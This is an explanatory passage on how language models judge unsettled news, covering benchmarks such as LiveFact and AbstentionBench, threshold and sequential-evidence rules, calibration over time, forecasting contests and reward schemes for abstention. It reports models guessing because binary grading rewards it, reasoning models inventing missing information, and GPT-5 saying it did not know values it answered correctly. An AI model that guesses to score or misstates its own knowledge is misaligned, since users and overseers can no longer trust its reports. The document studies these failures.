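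ChatGPT gave a better reply in NPR's test when asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan calling for the president's resignation. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data. The reply identifies who is behind the figure and what evidence is missing. It lacked only one item on the checklist for a suspended answer, a statement that an audited count would settle the question.

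None of these audits can catch a premature conclusion that happens to be correct, such as "yes, it was arson" two hours into the warehouse fire, because the testers grade answers against what turned out to be true. To catch it, they would need an answer key that changes with the date.

### Grading against the evidence of the day

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a key. They collected 737 events from the "World" section of Google News during November 2025. For each event, they searched for web pages that had appeared by each of three dates: three days before the headline, the day of the headline, and three days after it. This gave them 25,064 pieces of evidence. For copyright reasons, they kept only the title, source and publication time of each page, not the full text.

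A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, with roughly equal numbers of real, fake and ambiguous claims. Human reviewers checked the claims and labeled each one for every date, based on whether an expert could judge it correctly from the evidence available by then. A true claim is therefore "ambiguous" on a date before any report confirmed it.

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
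|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

LiveFact has two modes with different answer keys. Classification mode gives each claim a single label based on hindsight, whatever the date of the evidence. Inference mode uses a label that depends on that date. Suppose two countries sign a treaty, and a model has to use only headlines from three days earlier to judge the claim that they signed it. The correct answer is "real" in classification mode and "ambiguous" in inference mode.

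To keep models from answering from memory, Xu and colleagues used events from after the August 2025 knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study. They also plan monthly updates. To check for memorised answers, they replace the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and measure how often a model changes its verdict and how much its score drops. The new names should make little difference to a model that judges only from the evidence.

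The next table gives results, in per cent, for seven of the 18 models in the main comparison. The last row, calculated from the label counts, gives the score a program would get by always answering "ambiguous".

| Model | Classification accuracy, three days before | Inference accuracy, three days before | Inference macro-F1, three days before | Inference macro-F1, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
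| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 82.8 | 60.9 | 69.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 78.7 | 60.3 | 45.1 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 84.2 | 30.5 | 16.9 |

The program in the last row does not use the evidence, but its accuracy on the earliest slice, 84.2%, is higher than that of any model in the study. This is because 3,698 of the 4,392 labels there are "ambiguous". Xu and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also report a score called macro-averaged F1.

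To calculate it, they take each label in turn and work out two proportions. Precision, $P$, is how often the model was right when it used the label. Recall, $R$, is how many of the claims that deserved the label received it. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro average is the plain mean of the three F1 scores, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. A program that always answers "ambiguous" has a precision of 0.842 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 there is 0.914. It scores zero on the other two labels because it never uses them, and its macro-F1 is (0.914 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.305. GPT-5.2 gets 0.642, so it must also have correctly labelled a fair number of the claims that the early evidence did settle.

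Llama 3.3 70B makes the opposite mistake. It was right on 23.7% of the earliest slice, or about 1,041 claims. The correct answer was "ambiguous" for 3,698 claims in that slice. Even if all the model's correct answers were among these, it failed to answer "ambiguous" on at least 2,657 of them, or 72%. Xu and colleagues describe the model as overconfident, and these results support that description.

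Their measure of whether a model is aware of uncertainty is less convincing. They subtract a model's classification accuracy from its inference accuracy on the earliest slice and call the result the reasoning gap. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap, at 38 points, and they class it as aware of uncertainty. But the program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of almost 51 points, so a large gap shows only that a model is willing to answer "ambiguous", whether or not that is the right answer. With evidence from three days after the headline, Llama 3.1 8B gets only half the claims right. That would fit a model that still answers "ambiguous" too often, although other mistakes could produce the same score.

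### What LiveFact's earliest slice leaves out

The earliest slice also differs from the warehouse fire, because three days before a headline the event has usually not happened yet. A model that has to judge whether two countries signed a treaty, using headlines from before the ceremony, is in effect forecasting. Xu and colleagues point out that there is rarely enough evidence to verify a claim before an event, and they warn that a high classification score on this slice may reflect guesswork.

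The two later slices do cover the event, but little changes between them. The number of ambiguous claims falls by 2,100 from three days before the headline to the day itself, but by only 109, about 2.5% of all claims, over the next three days. So for most claims, the reviewers thought the headlines available by the end of the first day were as good as those available three days later. Any confused hours with a single unnamed witness fall inside one slice, so LiveFact can't show how a model would have replied during them. Slices cut every few hours, on stories whose first reports were wrong or incomplete, would be a much better test.

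"Ambiguous" also covers two different replies. In the hindsight key, 1,473 claims are permanently ambiguous. If they were also ambiguous at the start, about 2,225 of the 3,698 ambiguous claims on the earliest slice were only temporarily unsettled. The right reply to these is "not yet", while for the rest it is closer to "the reports don't settle this". Models get the same mark for answering "ambiguous" in both cases, and they never have to name the missing evidence.

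LiveFact is still the closest thing here to a test of suspended judgment on news, because it penalises correct guesses made too early. But on the earliest slice, a good inference score mostly shows that a model can avoid stating as fact something that hasn't happened, a useful ability that several models lacked.

### Training in reasoning made models hold back less

LiveFact compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show which part of their training made them cautious or rash. Kirichenko and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *AbstentionBench*, the collection of unanswerable questions that includes "stale" ones and mathematics problems with sentences missing. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, the first model was made by training the second further to write out long reasoning. The reasoning versions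 abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them abstain even less on unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction at the start of the conversation increased abstention, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

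Besides stale questions, questions with unknown answers and questions with missing context, the benchmark includes subjective questions, questions whose meaning is unclear, and questions that rest on a false premise, like the one about Ukraine bombing the monastery. Performance varied widely between datasets. Models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in the Known Unknowns dataset and almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made hardly any difference, since Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion.

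The stale questions, which come from a dataset called FreshQA, are the closest to news. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest training cutoff among the models. On this dataset, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't teach a model which ones may be out of date.

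LiveFact tests some reasoning models newer than those in *AbstentionBench*, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Xu and colleagues gave them up to 1,024 tokens per reply because the usual limit of 128 cut them off before they reached a verdict. On the earliest slice, Kimi K2 Thinking scored a macro-F1 of 42.1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 50.8, both well below GPT-5.2. With evidence from three days after the headline, gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than GPT-5.2, so its weakness was specific to claims that the evidence couldn't yet settle. This fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to reasoning training.

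## When is waiting better than answering, and what does calibration mean over time?

Anyone who can label a claim "ambiguous" now and "real" later has to decide how confident to be before calling it real. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for machines that read printed characters and could either name a letter or leave the image to a person. He showed that such a machine does best if it names the most probable letter whenever that letter's probability is above a threshold. The threshold depends only on how bad errors and rejections are.

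### The threshold for a single answer

Suppose a right answer earns a chatbot 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and no answer earns 0. If its favoured answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-3) = 4p - 3.$$

The expected score is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.75. At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 points, and at 70% it is worth −0.2, so "I don't know" is better. For a penalty of $c$ points the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, which gives 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The low threshold is fine for a neighbour who is curious about the warehouse fire, but too low for an insurer about to accuse the owner of arson.

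The rule assumes that $p$ is accurate. A chatbot that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will answer and lose 0.2 points on average each time.

### Adding a report that is on its way

Chow's rule treats the evidence as final. In the warehouse case a laboratory report is due, so the chatbot has a third option. Suppose the report will leave one answer or the other at 95%, and that the delay costs the reader 0.2 points. Waiting for the report and then answering is worth

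$$0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 - 0.2 = 0.95 - 0.15 - 0.2 = 0.6.$$

Answering now is worth $4p - 3$, which is more than 0.6 only if $p$ is above 0.9.

| Confidence now | Answer now | Permanent "I don't know" | "Not yet", then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 94% | 0.76 | 0 | 0.60 |

When a chatbot is between 75% and 90% confident, saying "not yet" is better than answering, but a permanent "I don't know" is not. If the laboratory had burned down too, so that the question could never be settled, a chatbot that was 80% confident should answer.

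Waiting gains points only when the report changes the early answer, so a report that couldn't change it is never worth waiting for. If a chatbot puts the chance of arson at 80% on Monday, the report must have a 5 in 6 chance of pointing to arson, because 5/6 of 95% plus 1/6 of 5% is 80%. In five cases out of six, then, the reader gets the same answer the chatbot would have given on Monday and loses 0.2 points for the delay. In the sixth, waiting replaces an answer worth −2.8 points with one worth 0.8, a gain of 3.6 points, or 0.6 averaged over all six cases. Subtracting the 0.2 for the delay leaves 0.4, which is the difference between the last and second columns at 80%.

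More generally, if the better answer will have probability $r$ after the report and the penalty for waiting is $d$, answering now is better only when $p$ is above $r - d/4$. The range of $p$ in which waiting beats an otherwise acceptable answer shrinks as $d$ rises or $r$ falls.

| Report leaves the better answer at | Cost of delay | Answer now only above | Band above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 90% | 15 points |
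| 95% | 0.4 | 85% | 10 points |
| 95% | 0.8 | 75% | none |
| 90% | 0.2 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 0.2 | 75% | none |

A strong report is also worth less if it may never come. If the 95% report has only a 50% chance of appearing, and its absence would not be evidence about the fire, the threshold for answering immediately falls from 90% to 85%. A report that will appear only after the reader has to act is worth nothing to that reader.

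All these figures also depend on somebody returning to the question. If the reader never asks it again and the software never reopens it, "not yet" has the same result as "I don't know", and the chatbot at 80% would have done better to answer.

### Evidence in instalments

News rarely arrives as a single report. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general form of the problem during the Second World War, with factory inspection as one application. An inspector tests items from a batch one at a time, and after each item can accept the batch, reject it or test another. Applied to the fire, Wald's sequential test asks of each piece of evidence $x_i$ how much more probable it would be if the fire was arson than if it was an accident, and multiplies the ratios:

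$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{arson})}{P(x_i \mid \text{accident})}$$

The chatbot answers "arson" when the product reaches an upper boundary, "accident" when it falls to a lower one, and "not yet" in between. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the boundaries are about 19 and 1/19. Three independent findings, each three times as probable under arson as under an accident, raise the product to 3, 9 and then 27, so the chatbot answers after the third. If the second finding instead pointed equally strongly to an accident, the product would return to 1. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations of this kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

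The best boundaries for waiting depend on what evidence is still to come. With the rewards above and one laboratory report still due, the chatbot should wait while the chance of arson is between 10% and 90%. Once the report has arrived and no more evidence is due, the boundaries narrow to 25% and 75%, which is Chow's threshold applied to both answers.

News reports are often not independent. Two websites that copy the radio item about the man at the loading dock add no new evidence. A model that counts three separate reports would still multiply 3 by 3 by 3 and conclude that the fire was arson, even though all three reports rely on the same unnamed witness.

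*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to a model that is still writing out its reasoning. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and giving up earns a fixed amount in between. The model should give up as soon as its expected reward from continuing falls below that amount. Setting the amount at 0.75 reproduces the threshold in the fire example, because the threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards.

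A small network trained on the language model's internal activity estimated the chance of eventual success. Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems when it answered all of them. When the rule let it finish only one in ten, it got 64% of those right, compared with 34% for the comparison methods.

Such a model can wait only for more of its own thinking, so the method determines when to stop reasoning and doesn't address pending news. But one of the paper's proofs also applies to waiting for news. Giving up at a low point is a mistake if the reasoning would have recovered later, and in that case a rule that delays the decision can do better. The paper calls this the "option value of waiting". Similarly, low confidence on Monday is a poor reason to drop the question about the fire for good.

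### Why not give a probability at once?

So far the chatbot has had to either give a verdict or withhold one. It could instead reply "80%" immediately and let readers apply their own thresholds. This helps because the chatbot doesn't know whether it is talking to the neighbour or the insurer, and both can use the same number.

But some readers will take "80%" to mean "yes" and act on it. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, warn, without having tested it, that people tend to trust numbers that look calibrated more than they should. And an insurer who reads only "80%" on Monday doesn't learn that a laboratory report is pending, so can't tell whether to hire an investigator or wait a week. The calculation above needed the strength of the report and the cost of the delay as well as $p$. The reader usually knows the cost, but can get $p$ and the strength of the report only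 from the reply.

### Calibration with a date attached

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. When evidence keeps arriving, testers have to specify which evidence the chatbot had when it answered. If it puts the chance of arson at 30% two hours into a fire, evidence that arrives on day nine doesn't make that estimate a mistake. To check such estimates, a tester would collect the files on many fires, remove everything added after the first two hours, and see whether about 30 in every 100 fires the chatbot rated at 30% turned out to be arson.

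Measuring calibration across all dates together can hide serious errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 70% confidence to 100 answers at hour two and gets 50 right, then gives 70% to another 100 on day nine and gets 90 right. Over all 200 answers it is right 70% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though it was much too confident early on and not confident enough later.

*TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dates apart for a related purpose. Its 1,485 questions concern recurring official publications, such as climate bulletins. For each question, a model sees the data and earlier documents but not the new publication, and a grader checks whether the model's written claims rest on evidence from before the publication date. *TimeSage-EV* scores accuracy and report quality but not stated confidence.

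Confidence at one date should also fit with confidence at the next. Today's confidence should equal the average of tomorrow's possible confidences, each weighted by its probability:

$$p_t = E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{evidence at } t\,]$$

The chatbot at 80% meets this condition because it gives the report a 5/6 chance of raising its estimate to 95% and a 1/6 chance of lowering it to 5%, for a weighted average of 80%. A chatbot that puts arson at 60% but gives the report equal chances of moving its estimate to 95% or 45% does not meet it. Those average 70%, so its estimate should already be 70%. If a chatbot can predict which way new evidence will move its estimate on average, its current estimate leaves out information it already has.

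Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses departures from it to measure what it calls belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards the view one already favoured, regardless of the evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property for a series of answers that a model generates to one question, conditioning only on its own earlier answers. Because there is no outside evidence, any systematic drift must come from the model.

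The condition allows large changes, as long as nobody could have predicted their direction. We can also use it to calculate how much a report should help. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A well-calibrated chatbot at 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After the report, its expected score will be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so waiting reduces the expected score by about 70%.

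Consistency isn't enough by itself. A chatbot that answers "30%" about every fire on every date also satisfies the martingale condition, because new evidence never changes its forecast.

### Facts go out of date at different speeds

Knowledge stored in a model's parameters can be correct when training ends and wrong a month later. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) model this in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*. If a fact changes at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the probability that it still holds a time $\tau$ after the last check is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$.

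Suppose the official death toll after an earthquake changes every six hours on average, and the pope every ten years. A toll last checked twelve hours ago then has only about a 14% chance of being current, while the name of a pope last checked a year ago has about a 90% chance. So in May 2025, a model without a search tool could have been quite confident that Francis was still pope and been well calibrated, even though it was wrong. The same mistake is harder to excuse in a chatbot that can search, because it can easily check.

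A constant rate is a crude assumption, since elections fall on known dates and death tolls settle after a few weeks. But it shows why applying the same discount to all old knowledge won't work. The claim that no laboratory report has appeared also expires, and does so faster as the report's due date approaches, so a suspended answer needs a date.

Merimi and colleagues focus mainly on decisions that people carry out later. In their example, a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30, and the assistant picks the best one nearby. At 18:40 the electricity company announces works that will cut the power to that district from 19:50, so a choice that was right at 13:05 is wrong by dinner time. Merimi and colleagues give every decision six timestamps: when somebody wrote the evidence, when somebody last verified it, when the model decided, the last moment to change the decision, when the user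 acts, and when the result is known. Even if the evidence was fresh at 13:05, the probability that it still holds at 20:30 can't exceed $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time in between and $\lambda$ is the rate at which such evidence goes out of date. Only news from those hours can help, and it has to arrive while the user can still change the booking.

They tested this on invented decisions and news notices. In one set of 128 decisions, half should have changed. When models received only the notices related to each decision, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with the right choice 99% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 70% and Mistral's Ministral 8B 59%. The two weaker models often abandoned a good plan because of a disruption that would be over before it mattered.

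The most useful device for delivering the news was a list of "watch conditions". When a model decides, it writes three to eight descriptions of events that would spoil the plan, and a program matches incoming notices against them. The best version caught 92% of the decisive notices and delivered 20 misleading ones. Matching against all the background facts on file caught every decisive notice but delivered 89 misleading ones. A watch condition is very close to the part of a suspended answer that names the missing evidence, except that it is written for a program. It could reopen a question that the user has forgotten, a step that was assumed in the waiting calculation.

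### Questions about time that no later evidence will settle

Models also make mistakes about when a fact was true. Asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, OpenAI's GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. She had divorced in 1965, so the correct reply is that there is no answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "No Answer" to such questions, which they took from TimeQA, a dataset that pairs questions about dated facts with long documents, some of which don't support any answer.

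Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on worked examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. Its exact-match accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on the easier questions and 5.8 points higher on the harder ones. Its abstention was less stable. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, but it abstained on everything when the researchers raised the share to 50%.

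These questions are about time, but the evidence for them doesn't change. Anna Karina had no husband in 1966, and no new document will alter that, so the model never had to distinguish a question that has no answer from one that can't be answered yet.

### Does a model know what day it is?

To judge how stale a fact is, a model needs today's date and some idea of when its own knowledge ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured what year a model treats as the present in two ways. The first was to ask for the current year. The second was to give the model an opening such as "In 2019 there" and see whether it continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense was no longer more probable.

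In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied current date was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. When asked the current year, fine-tuned models also gave one close to the end of their training data. So by default, a model behaves as if no time has passed since its training.

Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that models gave in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. Chatbot software commonly puts the date in the prompt, so the result suggests that a chatbot can report the right date while some of its wording still fits an earlier year. It is unclear how much this affects replies about the news, because the models were fairly small and choosing between "was" and "will" is very different from judging evidence.

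In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify where their knowledge stops. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Models had to pick the right value from a short list and, in a separate question, choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". The researchers removed cases that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would score about 27% on the rest.

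The next table splits the results at the date when each model's measured knowledge ran out.

| Model | Denied knowing, before that date | Right on the facts it denied knowing | Denied knowing, after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% |

GPT-5 stopped reporting knowledge in the quarter when its knowledge ended, but Llama 3.3 kept reporting it for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. A developer who relied on Llama's self-reports to filter its answers would accept many confident answers that were no better than guesses.

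Qian and colleagues conclude that "I do not know" is unreliable in the stronger models, since GPT-5 picked the right value for three-quarters of the facts it said it didn't know. Under Chow's rule, though, that reply can be defensible. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, a model with a 75% chance of being right gains nothing on average by answering. The reply still omits useful information, because it doesn't tell the reader that the model had a 75% chance of being right.

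Telling a model to pretend that it is an earlier date doesn't remove what it learned later, which matters especially to anyone who wants to train or test models on time-sliced evidence. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was the end of the previous month and to predict the outcome. Its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. For example, after denying that it knew Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, it picked the correct price, to the cent, from four values.

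### How good are the probabilities?

Rules for when a model should wait depend on trustworthy confidence estimates, and the best evidence on those comes from forecasting, where AI systems have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, disputes this, objecting that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event serves as a probability.

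A contest with fresh human forecasts weakens the objection about the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Humans still took the top four individual places.

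These contests measure accuracy, which depends on more than calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report accuracy and calibration separately. They posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let models search only pages published before that date. To measure calibration, they sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the gap between that probability and the share of events that happened. The average gap was about 6 percentage points (0.058) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 11 (0.110) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

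With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts fell evenly across the ten groups would show a gap of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with very good calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's probably reflects real miscalibration.

Even well-calibrated models made substantial errors. The most accurate model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than that forecaster, with or without search. Search improved every model's overall score. The models were also compared with the market on 54 questions that had a market price, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfection scores 100. With search, six of the eight models beat the market or came within about three points of it. Without search, all eight scored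 below the market.

It is much less clear how calibration changes as the training cutoff recedes. Li and colleagues gave six older models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search, and compared events from before the end of 2024 with events from after mid-2025. The four Claude models scored slightly better on the later events, by 0.01 to about 0.03 on the Brier scale, so their scores did not collapse at the cutoff. But Li and colleagues list cutoffs later than mid-2025 for three of the four, so some of the "later" events may have been in their training data. They also pool everything after the boundary, so a question about the following week counts the same as one about the following year.

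More is known about how the time left before an answer arrives affects forecasting. In *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), ten models forecast 150 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi at five points in each market's life. The models did best relative to the market early on, when uncertainty was high, and much worse near the end. The market's own price usually improves as the outcome approaches, so the models' forecasts did not necessarily get worse. But the result suggests that models use late evidence less well than traders do, and late evidence is the reason to postpone an answer. Web search helped every model overall, but lowered the score in 12% of the combinations of model and time point.

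Most of these questions concern events that haven't happened yet, unlike the cause of the warehouse fire, but a few are closer to that case. On 1 July, Wang and colleagues asked whether British economic growth in the second quarter would beat the first quarter's figure. The quarter was already over, but the statistics office wouldn't publish its estimate until 13 August, so nobody could look up the answer yet. When they examined errors on individual questions, they found that one recurring mistake was giving a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date shared on social media, more weight than a newer official statement. A chatbot that made the same mistake would give more weight to what the man at the loading dock said than to the police statement released a day later.

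## Which rewards make premature conclusions costly?

Suppose, two hours into the warehouse fire, a well-calibrated model puts the chance of arson at 60%. A definite "yes" would be premature. Whether training discourages that reply depends on how many points developers give for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "that can't be settled yet." If there is a 60% chance that a fire was arson, answering "Yes, it was arson" scores 0.6 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

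Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The other, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". A model that admits uncertainty therefore ranks below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

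They propose writing a confidence target into each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is an application of Chow's threshold rule. (For a 75% target, the paper lists a penalty of 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should answer when the target is 50% but not when it is 75%. Because each question includes its own target, testers don't have to agree on one penalty for every use, and a single model could in principle serve both the curious neighbour and the insurer.

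Models don't seem to respond much to being told that wrong answers will be penalized. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. On school mathematics problems, the error rate hardly changed as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Those models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the result is a reason to put the penalty into the training reward as well as the prompt.

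### Making wrong answers cost something

The simplest change is to score abstentions above wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compares this with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else. Under the two-level reward, if a group of sampled replies contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about which is better. Under the three-level reward, the abstentions in that group get a positive advantage.

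At 60% confidence, though, answering "yes" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should still guess. The reward discourages only answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or +0.5 points. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right is worth $2p-1$ points on average, so these values move the threshold for answering to 25% and 75%. With +0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain. They conclude that 0 works best, but they judge this with a score that matches the 0 reward, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. If the score also gave half a point per abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would come out ahead, by about 51.6 to 49.2. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 50% is the right threshold for news.

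Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty for wrong answers in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. Answering "yes" at 60% confidence therefore has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4\lambda$, which falls below zero when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Value of "yes" at 60% | Better reply |
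|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | "Yes" |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | "Yes" |
| 2 | 67% | −0.2 | No verdict |
| 5 | 83% | −1.4 | No verdict |
| 10 | 91% | −3.4 | No verdict |

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. They also tried to train one mathematics model for all of them, with a random penalty stated in the prompt for each problem. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They suspect that a changing penalty acts partly as noise during training. It may therefore be hard to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target is given in the question, which is what Kalai and colleagues propose.

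The training algorithm can also cancel a penalty. GRPO, the method described earlier, divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model writes four replies about a fire, two saying "yes" and two saying "not yet":

- If the fire was arson, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each "yes" gets an advantage of +1.
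- If it was an accident, the rewards are −3, −3, 0 and 0. The mean is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so each "yes" gets an advantage of −1.

The division removes the factor of 3, so over 100 such fires, training pushes towards "yes" 60 times and away from it 40 times with equal force, and the model learns to guess. Without the division, the advantages are +0.5 and −1.5. The total is 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 1.5 = −30, so the model learns to hold back.

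The size of the penalty has no effect here because a fire has only one cause, so the "yes" answers in a group are either all right or all wrong. It still has some effect on a mathematics problem, where replies often include both right and wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is probably the better choice for training on news too.

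*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. After GRPO computes the advantages from the three-level reward, the method adds $\lambda(1-2\hat{p})$ to the advantage of each abstention. Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers among the sampled replies that attempt one, and $\lambda$, normally 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\lambda = 1$, an abstention's advantage rises by 1 if every attempt fails and falls by 1 if every attempt succeeds.

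It sounds as if the threshold would adapt to the question, but it doesn't. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the average advantage of answering minus the advantage of abstaining is

$$\frac{2\hat{p}-1}{\sigma} + \lambda(2\hat{p}-1) = (2\hat{p}-1)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}+\lambda\right).$$

The last bracket is always positive, so the sign still changes at $\hat{p} = 0.5$, and TIAR changes only how hard training pushes the model. In a group with three right answers, two wrong answers and three abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 0.6, and the gap in favour of answering grows from 0.26 to 0.46. On questions like the warehouse one, where guesses succeed 60% of the time, TIAR would push the model harder towards a premature "yes".

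### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state both an answer and its confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score from the previous section. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

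$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The subtracted term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real probability. When the real probability is 60%, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 points on average, while a stated confidence of 100% earns 0.20. The $p^2$ term also rewards choosing the more likely answer, since "arson, 60%" earns 0.36 and "accident, 40%" earns 0.16.

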